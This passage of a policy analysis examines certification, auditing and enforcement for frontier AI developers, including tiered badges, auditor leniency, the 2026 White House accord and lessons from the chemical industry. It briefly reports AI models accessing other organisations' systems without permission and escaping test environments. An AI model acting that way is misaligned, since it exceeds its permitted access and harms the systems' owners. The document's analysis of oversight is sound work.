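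The standard contains 38 controls grouped under nine objectives, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. They cover matters such as risk assessments, company policies and data management. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* explains that a company selects the controls that apply to it in a document called a Statement of Applicability. The company must also determine the scope of its management system, which is covered in a separate clause of the standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Two certified companies may therefore have had different things inspected, so a customer needs to read the scope as well as the name of the certificate.

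Suppose Summit is certified. It has put someone in charge of cybersecurity risk, written an assessment of how its model might help attackers, and recorded the decision to release the model anyway. An auditor could find all of this in good order. But a customer could not learn from the certificate how often the model helped attackers in tests, how easily someone could get round its filters, or whether the decision to release it was wise. The customer could not even assume that a certified company builds AI, since the standard is also open to organisations that only use it, such as the hospital.

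The certificate still has some value, because a company without clear responsibilities or records will struggle to run a serious safety programme, and an AAL-2 auditor would want to see much of the same paperwork. But it covers only how a company is managed. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act's focus on individual AI systems.

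*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a certificate for the model instead, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft. A regulator would have to authorise any training run above a certain size. During training, it would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The model could go on sale only after passing them all. The hospital would learn far more about the product this way, but the paper lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among the major challenges. Inspecting a company's routines is much easier, which is probably one reason that certificate exists and the one for models doesn't.

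### One badge or three

Suppose, for simplicity, that a scheme scores the safety of each developer's work from 0 to 100. Four developers start at 30, 55, 70 and 90. Raising a score by 10 points costs 1 unit of money, and no developer lets its score fall.

The scheme first offers a single badge at 80, which brings its holder extra business worth 2. The developer at 70 pays 1 to reach 80 and gains 2, so it improves. The developers at 55 and 30 would have to pay 2.5 and 5, so neither improves. The developer at 90 gets the badge without changing anything.

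Now suppose the scheme offers Bronze at 40, Silver at 60 and Gold at 80, with badges worth 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The developer at 30 improves, because reaching Bronze costs 1 and the badge is worth 1.2. The developer at 70 already qualifies for Silver and stays where it is, because Gold would cost 1 and add only 0.4. The developer at 55 already has Bronze and doesn't improve either, because Silver would cost 0.5 and add only 0.4.

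| Starting score | With a single badge at 80 | With tiers at 40, 60 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total: 245 | 255 | 255 |

The totals are equal, so the choice depends on which developer has the more dangerous model. The single badge is clearly better if the developer at 70 trains a frontier model and the one at 30 makes a tool for sorting invoices, but the tiers are better if the developer at 30 has the dangerous model.

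Customers do learn more from the tiers, which separate the four developers into three groups instead of two. But developers also receive more reward for the same improvement, a total of 6 compared with 4 under the single badge, which gives two developers 2 each. Much of the difference goes to the developers at 55 and 70 for work they had already done.

### Why a low tier can weaken the top one

The developer at 70 passed up Gold because it had a comfortable alternative. Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, found the same effect in a model of environmental labels, where customers can't judge a product's quality even after using it. Some producers can improve cheaply and others only at high cost. Each chooses whichever label earns it more, and the operator decides how strict each label is.

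Suppose low-cost producers would accept a label with a strictness of up to 9 if it were the only one, and high-cost producers would accept up to 3. If the operator adds a basic label at 3, low-cost producers can choose it instead, so they will accept a top label of at most 6. In the model, each unit of strictness in the basic label lowers the maximum strictness of the top label by one unit.

With four low-cost producers and six high-cost ones, a single label at 9 gives 4 × 9 = 36 units of protection, while two tiers give (4 × 6) + (6 × 3) = 42. With six low-cost producers and four high-cost ones, the single label is better, giving 54 units compared with 48 for the tiers. Tiers also depend on a large difference in costs. If low-cost producers would accept only 5, a basic label at 3 would limit the top label to 2, which is lower than the basic one. The operator would then do better to set one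 label at 3 that every producer could meet.

These results assume an operator that wants as much protection as possible, such as an environmental group. An industry association that wants the highest total profit chooses tiers in more situations, and it makes the basic label weaker than even the high-cost producers would like. A weak basic label makes the top one stand out, so producers that hold the top label can charge more. Still, an industry scheme often attracts more producers, because an environmental group sometimes prefers a single strict label that many of them can't meet.

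SAFA's founders might have a similar reason to support an easy bottom tier, since it would pose little threat to their own top badges. But Fischer and Lyon's model assumes many small producers that can't set prices, while frontier AI has only a few large developers. The model is therefore a better guide to the founders' incentives than to how strongly they would act on them.

A rival operator doesn't necessarily help. Fischer and Lyon found that when an environmental group and an industry association can both offer tiers, they offer the same two labels, set at the most profitable level for each kind of producer. This leads to less protection than the environmental group would achieve alone. The published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (2019), reaches the same conclusion about protection. But an earlier draft, *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabels*, predicted that each operator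 would offer a single label and that the industry's would be stricter. Small changes in the assumptions can evidently reverse such predictions, so charter designers shouldn't rely on them too heavily.

### Hidden rejections

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer knows which badge it can get. In practice, a developer may apply for Gold, fail, and then quietly take Silver. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies what happens when certifiers keep such failures secret.

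Suppose half of all developers would pass the Gold examination, but none knows in advance whether it will. Customers pay 10 for a model they know to be Gold quality and 4 for one they know to be ordinary. Both kinds qualify for Silver, which reliably excludes anything worse. If every developer applied for Silver without trying for Gold, customers would pay the average, 7.

Each developer would then be tempted to try Gold first. It has a 50% chance of earning 10. If it fails, it can still sell for 7 with a Silver badge, though the delay reduces the value of that sale by 10%. It therefore expects to earn 5 + (0.5 × 0.9 × 7) = 8.15, more than the 7 from going straight to Silver. But every developer reasons this way, so the only ones left with Silver are those that failed Gold. Customers realize this and pay just 4 for a Silver model. Each developer now expects 5 + (0.5 × 0.9 × 4) = 6.8, less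 than the 7 it would have earned if they had all gone straight to Silver.

Publishing failed attempts would remove the temptation to try for Gold. A developer that failed Gold would get 4 whatever the others did, so it would expect 6.8 from trying for Gold and 7 from going directly to Silver. The developers would be better off if they settled on the outcome that was best for them. But customers would know less, because the Silver badge would cover both good and ordinary models.

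The effect on safety could be worse. When sellers in Farhi and colleagues' model could choose how much effort to put into quality, publishing rejections either lowered quality or left it unchanged. If every acceptable developer takes the same Silver badge, a developer gains nothing from extra care. This is an objection to requiring a safety scheme to publish every refusal. But the objection assumes shrewd customers and examiners who never make mistakes, and Farhi and colleagues acknowledge that the case for openness is stronger when buyers are naive.

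An operator can avoid much of the problem by examining each developer once and publishing the level it reached. Developers would have no failed applications to hide, and customers would still learn which models were Gold quality. In the example, developers would expect 7 minus the extra cost of the finer examination, so they would prefer this system to the secretive one if that extra cost were less than 0.2. Farhi and colleagues find that full grades are most likely where they are cheap to produce and applicants are in a hurry. Frontier developers are usually in a hurry, but examining their models thoroughly is expensive.

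Certifiers are unlikely to publish rejections voluntarily, because applicants choose the certifier and prefer one that keeps rejections private. A dominant top-tier certifier also benefits from secrecy because a rival's lower badge loses value if customers suspect that its holders have already failed elsewhere. Customers or governments would probably have to insist on disclosure.

### When a low tier helps small developers

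The developer at 30 could use Bronze as a first step towards higher tiers. It could never have afforded to reach 80, the score required for the single badge, but it could afford the ten points it needed for Bronze. A small company that organises its test records for Bronze has also done part of the work for Silver. The developers at 55 and 70, however, could earn lower-tier badges at little cost and without improving. Bronze's usefulness therefore depends on which developers take it and whether the next tier is worth the cost.

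One remedy is to widen the difference in value between tiers. If large customers bought only from Gold members and raised the value of Gold to 2.7, the developer at 70 would improve, because moving up from Silver would gain it 1.1 at a cost of 1. The developer at 30 would still take Bronze, and the total would rise to 265. This remedy works only if customers can tell the tiers apart. If the website shows the same Lakeside logo for every member, Bronze may be worth nearly as much as Gold.

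The operator could also refuse to renew Bronze. The developer at 55 would then have to pay 0.5 for Silver, which is worth 1.6, or have no badge, so it would improve. But the developer that climbed from 30 to 40 would need to spend another 2 to reach Silver, so it would drop out. A time limit on Bronze suits a scheme that has small steps between tiers or helps small members with the cost.

The most promising remedy may be to close the lower tiers to developers of dangerous models. If the developer at 70 trains such a model, it must choose between Gold and no certification, as it did between the single badge and nothing, so it pays 1 to reach 80. The developer at 30 can still start with Bronze, and the total is again 265, without any change in what customers will pay. The recommendation of AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced companies follows a similar principle.

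But this remedy can backfire if the dangerous model belongs to a developer far from the top. If the developer at 55 had it, reaching 80 would cost 2.5 and the badge would be worth only 2, so the developer would leave the scheme and stay at 55. No outside auditor would then read its test records.

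## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

An outside auditor who reads a developer's test records may discover a broken promise. For the discovery to have any effect, someone has to tell the people who could act on it, and the developer has to either fix the fault or lose something it values. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is the most prominent joint promise to bring in outside auditors, so it is a useful case for examining what would happen if a developer broke its promise.

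### What the six companies signed

The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September, along with Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. CNA (2026) reports that the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and that the White House then announced dates for some of the work.

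| Layer | What the September text describes | What the White House announced in December | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent hacking | Announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the controls must be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
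| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what they can see and who reads the results |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What the committee must do about a serious problem |

The accord says that companies "should" put these layers in place, as Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. That word alone is only a recommendation, but The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the signatories declare that each company is "committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. The six therefore made a promise, though Trump could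 call it only "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it.

As of 4 December 2026, none of the deadlines had passed, so no company had missed one. Two signatories had already started on the third layer. METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had presented its November programme with four evaluators as fulfilling the accord. The accord accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, but the evaluator is supposed to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work. OpenAI gave each of its four partners a narrower job, and it isn't clear that together they cover the full assessment.

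The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing which standards to apply. The board committees might then hold their first meetings with no audit report to read, since even the most limited of the AI Assurance Levels takes weeks to a few months. A company could meet every deadline and still have no outside evidence that its controls work.

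### One promise, from text to penalty

In the first layer, companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

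As a requirement, the sentence is both too strict and too loose. No developer can be certain that its models will never do this, so a reader has to guess how much failure is acceptable. "Unintended" is also hard to pin down. If an engineer leaves an internet connection open by mistake and an agent uses it, the company could argue that the agent only did what its settings allowed. A version that an auditor could check would require developers to block outside network access by default, log every attempt to get around the block, and tell the auditor about each successful attempt within 72 hours.

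The third layer has a similar flaw. The auditor assesses whether controls are operating "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer that monitors a tenth of its agents could pass if it never meant to monitor the rest. The minimum standards due in January could close this gap if they apply to all six companies. However, the White House described them only as "minimum internal standards", which could mean that each company writes its own.

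An auditor can't check compliance with even a precise requirement without seeing the evidence, and the accord gives auditors no right to any particular records. Some of the most important evidence is informal. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who had read only OpenAI's written policies would have missed these warnings, and OpenAI's current evaluators can't read its staff messaging tool.

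The auditor then has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no single testing method. One auditor could therefore call an open internet connection a failure of control, and another an area for improvement. A company can also avoid a bad finding by narrowing the audit's scope, for instance to the models customers use.

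If the auditor finds a breach, it reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the report. National Law Review warns that the public may have to rely on what the companies choose to say about their own audits. A company can reasonably keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret, but not how many serious problems the auditor found or how many the company has fixed.

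The accord is firmer about repair, which appears in both the second and fourth layers. But it sets no deadline, and a company can keep running the model in the meantime. It also does not specify who confirms the repair, so an auditor might have to rely on the company's word, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI's patches. If the company leaves a fault unrepaired, the accord has no penalty.

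A breach hurts a developer only if the requirement is clear, the evidence is available, the finding is honest, the result is public and the penalty is real. As a rough illustration, if each of these five conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a breach leads to a penalty about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To deter a developer that saves 10 units by breaking its promise, the penalty would then have to exceed about 30 units. If the result becomes public only 10% of the time, with the other conditions unchanged, the chance of a penalty falls to about 4% and the penalty has to exceed 244 units. Few voluntary schemes could impose that, so strengthening the weakest condition is usually a better deterrent than increasing the penalty.

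### Why the auditor may be lenient

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays it. The auditor may be lenient in order to keep the client, which is a greater danger than bribery.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $3 million in profit from future work for a developer. A harsh report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to hire someone else next time, which costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If the auditor softens the report, it has a 5% chance of being found out and losing $10 million in other business, an expected loss of $0.5 million. The auditor does better by softening the report, even if the developer never asks it to.

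A developer that wants to convince sceptical customers has a reason to pick a strict auditor, and Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. But a strict auditor helps the developer only if customers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Otherwise lenient auditors can undercut strict ones, as sellers of bad cars undercut sellers of good ones in Akerlof's market for used cars. According to its summary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary on the accord, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

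Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't define independence or address conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm auditing controls it helped to design. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they begin, and their reports to state what the audit left out. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her description of the gap agrees with National Law Review's.

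### Four remedies

Accreditation means an outside body checks whether auditors are competent and impartial. Rotation forces a developer to change auditors after a fixed term. With pooled fees, developers pay auditors through a common fund. With outside appointment, someone other than the developer chooses the auditor. Each remedy changes a different part of the auditor's calculation, as the same invented figures show.

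| Arrangement | What changes | Cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a soft report | Which is cheaper for the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Nothing | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Soft |
| Accreditation with repeat checks | Chance of exposure rises from 5% to 20% | $1.5 million | $2 million | Harsh |
| Rotation | Future profit from the client falls to $0.6 million | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | Harsh |
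| Pooled fees, developer still chooses | Only the source of the money | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Soft |
| Outside appointment | Developer can't replace the auditor | Nothing | $0.5 million | Harsh |

Accreditation works here only because the accrediting body repeats some of the audits; the credential alone wouldn't change the result. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) gives a possible example from SOC 2, a common type of security report on software companies. Jake Nix, an executive at the firm, claims that a growing number of auditors own shares in the platforms that build their clients' controls, although the accountants' professional code forbids it. RISCPoint sells compliance services and the claim comes from a press release, so it needs independent confirmation. If the claim is true, even an established profession with clear rules has trouble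 enforcing them.

Accrediting auditors of frontier AI is harder still, because the work needs two kinds of expertise. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. A strict accreditation rule written for one group would exclude the other. California has just created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That process may show whether one system can cover both groups.

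Rotating auditors after a short term would remove them just as they became useful, because an auditor needs months to learn how a developer's systems work and a high-assurance audit takes several years. The table also makes rotation look better than it is by considering one client at a time. An auditor that leaves OpenAI will want work from the other five signatories, and if they hear that the auditor was difficult, it could lose much more than one client's fees.

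Pooling audit fees does not reduce leniency as long as the developer still chooses its auditor, so a charter that advertised pooled fees as proof of independence would be overstating their effect. A pooled fund could still pay for audits of small developers that can't afford them, and protect auditors from developers that threaten to pay late.

Having an outside body appoint the auditor deals with the problem most directly, though the auditor may then want to please that body. If SAFA's founders appointed the auditor, the developers would still be choosing it, but collectively. A government could appoint it instead, but Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had been sceptical of the most likely evaluators because of their ideological leanings, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The Cato Institute, a libertarian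 think tank, prefers to let companies choose freely because this avoids the usual faults of government licensing.

Combining remedies looks better than relying on any single one. An independent panel could keep a list of accredited auditors and randomly assign one to each developer for perhaps four years. The developer could object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest but could not request a particular one. It could still pay the auditor directly, since payment does much less harm when the developer cannot choose its auditor.

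### When a broken promise is a deceptive claim

A voluntary promise can gain legal force once a company makes it in public. American law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. To prove deception, the agency has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. A company that advertises its membership in a charter and then ignores the rules may be misleading its customers.

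Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* explains that in these cases the FTC compares what a business told its users with what it did. One FTC complaint closely parallels a broken safety promise. Neovi ran an online service that created and delivered cheques, and the FTC alleged that it drew them on whatever bank account a customer named without verifying the customer's authority over the account. Neovi later told the public that it had adopted verification measures, but allegedly did not apply them consistently. A developer that announces network controls and applies them to only some of its agents could face a similar complaint.

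Mondaq describes settlements in the tens of millions of dollars, and sometimes $100 million or more. Some orders also require a company to change how it operates and accept continued monitoring, which could provide the outside checks that a safety charter lacked. However, the general ban on deception doesn't usually allow a fine for a first offence, so a developer's first case might end with an order, with fines only if it broke that order.

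How well this route works depends heavily on what the company promised. If Summit, the invented developer with the dangerous model, claims on its website that an outside auditor tests its controls every three months, but the auditor last came a year ago, the claim is plainly false. If Summit claims only to have "robust" controls and its agents then break into a hospital, its lawyers can reply that robust controls sometimes fail. The Cato Institute raises two questions that the accord leaves open: who would decide whether a company's controls count as robust, and whether a favourable audit would protect the company from legal action.

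Companies can also avoid liability for deception by changing a promise openly. Anthropic publicly dropped its pledge to pause, so a customer who signed up afterwards could hardly claim that the old pledge misled them. A developer that never made a promise can't be accused of breaking one. The law on deception therefore puts the most pressure on companies that make specific promises, which gives every signatory a reason to keep the next charter vague.

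Politics could further limit enforcement by the FTC. Duball notes that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, whose task is to keep the United States ahead in AI. The administration's 2025 AI plan told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden innovation, and the agency has since set aside an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. But DiResta finds in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency still pursues companies over allegedly deceptive claims about their AI products.

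An FTC investigation into AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, became public the day after the six companies signed the accord. It concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation could lead to the first real test of a safety promise, but there is no sign that it concerns the accord.

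The Cato Institute also has nearly the opposite worry. Because the accord sets no limits on punishment, the government might go beyond the FTC and use tools such as export controls, with little need to justify itself. A company then can't predict how it would be punished for a breach. A published scale of penalties would be fairer to a charter's members and would probably deter breaches better.

### Comparing the penalties

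A charter's operator can expel a member, lower its tier or publish what it did. Insurers and customers can impose costs of their own.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | When it hurts most | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | The operator or the other members | Customers or laws require membership | Members are afraid to use it |
| Loss of a tier | The operator | Buyers pay more for the higher tier | Buyers can't tell the tiers apart |
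| Publicity | The operator, auditors or journalists | The company is well known and sells on trust | Nobody publishes the finding |
| Worse insurance terms | Insurers | The company needs cover to win business | Insurers can't price rare disasters, or the company goes without cover |
| Lost contracts | Customers | A few large customers provide most of the revenue | Changing supplier costs the customer too much |

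Publicity is the cheapest of these and supports the others, because an insurer or customer can't react to a finding it never sees. Insurers have a reason to check carefully because their own money is at risk. But they base premiums on past losses, and they have very little experience of serious accidents with frontier models. A developer with enough cash may also decide to bear the risk itself.

Contracts are probably the most practical way to make a charter enforceable without a new law. The hospital group that buys only from Lakeside members at Silver or above could write that condition into its contracts. If a supplier then lost its Silver badge, the group could demand a fix, withhold payment or end the contract. It wouldn't need the FTC or have to prove that anyone deceived it. But the group would enforce the promises that matter to its patients, and probably not those about attacks on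 power stations.

Lawsuits by victims can cover some of that gap, and they don't depend on a charter. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California law on access to computer data. But a suit like that punishes harm, so a developer that broke its promises but happened to hurt nobody would have nothing to fear from it.

### Can a club of six expel a member?

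The White House accord has no procedure for expelling signatories, and expulsion might do a company little harm. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. An expelled company would be in the same position as Microsoft and Amazon, which have not obviously suffered from not signing.

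Even if membership became valuable, the other five companies would still have to weigh what they would lose by expelling a careless rival. Suppose its safety work scores 50 out of 100 inside the club but would fall to 30 outside, where it would answer to no auditor or board committee. Expelling it would make up for that 20-point loss only if letting it stay would tempt the other five to relax by more than 4 points each. In a club of 60, the other 59 would each have to relax by only about a third of a point. A small club therefore needs a much stronger reason to expel a member, even if everyone in it cares only about safety.

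These members' business interests could also influence their votes on expulsion. Nvidia sells chips to other AI developers, who might hesitate to expel a supplier they depend on. If customers had started to insist on membership, a company might vote to expel a competitor for commercial advantage. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development, and a vote by five rivals to exclude a sixth would risk another.

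Threatening expulsion has had some success in other trades, but it deters very little if nobody expects the club to follow through. If the other five members would expel a developer after 5% of breaches, and an expelled developer loses 50 units, the expected penalty for a breach is 2.5 units. If a public downgrade follows 80% of breaches, the expected penalty is 4 units, even though a downgraded developer loses only 5. The club can make a downgrade more certain by letting people outside the six companies decide on it, and by making it automatic when a developer misses a repair deadline. The developer would stay in the club, where the auditor could still see its records, and would regain its tier once the auditor confirmed the repair.

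## Measured results of similar schemes in other industries

No AI charter has run long enough to show whether its penalties work. Other industries have had similar schemes for decades, and the best evidence comes from American chemical companies. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports of toxic emissions from individual plants, so researchers can compare the emissions of companies that joined a scheme with those of companies that didn't.

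### Who joined Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to take part.

Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. Comparing industries with and without a code would therefore be misleading. It is better to compare a trade association's members with non-members in the same industry.

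Responsible Care had a lot in common with today's AI charters. Its codes contained over 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, but King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could satisfy this requirement. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

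King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted, so that a plant wouldn't count as dirty just because it was large or made a product that causes heavy pollution to manufacture.

Firms were more likely to join if they were large, well known or specialised in chemicals, or if their plants were dirtier than others of the same kind. Adverse selection predicts that dirtier firms will join, but there are other possible explanations. Dirty firms may have joined because they had the most to learn from other members, or members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. A customer who took membership as a sign of cleaner plants would have been wrong on average,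 at least by the official figures.

The threat of expulsion evidently didn't keep dirty firms out, but membership didn't get steadily worse either. King and Lenox found little difference between existing members and the firms that joined or left between 1991 and 1996, so clean firms don't seem to have left to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

Expulsion may have been a weak threat even if the association had been willing to use it. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* reports evidence from ten years of chemical industry data that firms took part to maintain a programme that helped the industry in general, rather than to get a benefit reserved for members. An expelled firm would still have enjoyed most of the industry-wide benefit. An Australian study of Responsible Care, the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, suggests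 that the majority may comply only if someone forces the code on the minority that would otherwise free-ride. A voluntary association can't force its code on a company that is willing to leave.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox measured firms against other plants in their line of business and found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, by about 6% of a standard deviation a year, a small difference. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and it shows no sign that the programme sped it up.

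After Responsible Care began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2, possibly because the programme drew attention to the firms outside it. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have cited impressive progress by its members even if it had caused none of it. The backers of an AI charter could easily make the same claim in a period when every developer's safety practices were improving.

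The main difficulty in this research is self-selection, since members may differ from non-members before they join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That work makes it cheaper for Dow to meet the requirements of Responsible Care, so Dow is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also enters the programme, although nothing about that plant has changed. Researchers can use such cases to estimate how membership affects a plant that wasn't the reason for joining.

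This method fails if Dow also installs the cleaner equipment it uses in New Jersey at its Louisiana plant, because the local pressure would then affect both plants directly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested statistically for this kind of problem and also tried other predictors of membership, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

An early version of a study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme, covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that, on average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several of the analyses, members' plants emitted 7% to 9% more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme. The published version, which covered 3,278 plants, estimated that membership increased a plant's total toxicity-weighted pollution by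 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

Firms that found it harder to cut pollution were more likely to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison would have made the programme look worse than it was. Even after the correction for this self-selection, only a small group of plants reduced their pollution because of the programme, and a much larger group increased it.

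### Fewer accidents, at least at first

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using a similar correction for self-selection, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same baseline. Both estimates suggest that membership helped, but they differ so much that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

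The same companies, following the same codes, may have prevented accidents but not pollution because an explosion hurts the company that causes it. An explosion can destroy equipment, stop production and injure staff, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) similarly suggest in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that safety measures are in every plant's own interest.

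If this explanation is right, getting developers to protect their model weights, which are valuable to them, will probably be easier under an AI charter than getting them to prevent misuse that mostly harms strangers. Promises to prevent such misuse need stronger checks and penalties.

The reduction in accidents may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found that membership had no significant effect. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

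### Protecting the industry's reputation

An accident at one company can lower its competitors' share prices. Earlier research on car recalls found that General Motors' shares lost more value than Ford's or Chrysler's when either of those companies recalled cars. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured this effect in the chemical industry. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed people, excluding Bhopal, and tracked the share prices of 735 firms for five days after each one.

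| Period | Average loss in share price for other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period. So in the years after Bhopal, a competitor's accident cost a company nearly as much as one of its own.

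The improvement under Responsible Care was that accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry than they would have earlier. But when another company had an accident, investors treated members no better than non-members. This fits the evidence that firms joined to help the industry as a whole.

Barnett and King think that information caused the change. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and coordinated their response when something went wrong. The researchers found no evidence that the change happened because people forgot about Bhopal over time. But other events affect share prices far more than a competitor's accident does, and the analysis explained only 1% to 2% of the variation.

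Judging by share prices, Responsible Care seems to have reassured investors during a period when its members were cutting pollution no faster than other firms. Some of that reassurance may have been justified, since accidents probably fell, but a charter can benefit its members without delivering everything it promised the public. Greater trust in AI companies after they sign a charter would therefore be poor evidence that the charter works.

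When a careless company's accident lowers every company's share price, careful companies have a reason to press the careless one to be safer. A charter that protects careful companies' share prices from such accidents, without making the careless company safer, removes some of that pressure.

### What changed when outside auditors arrived

The association that ran Responsible Care had trouble proving that members followed its codes, even those on openness. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one plant in ten overall. In 1996, the association introduced voluntary reviews by other members, which checked whether a company had suitable systems but not how much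 it polluted or whether it broke the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give them the information.

The association then made outside certification compulsory, which in principle fixed the programme's most obvious weakness. It announced the change in 2002, began requiring certificates in 2005, and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited firms inspected company headquarters and individual plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

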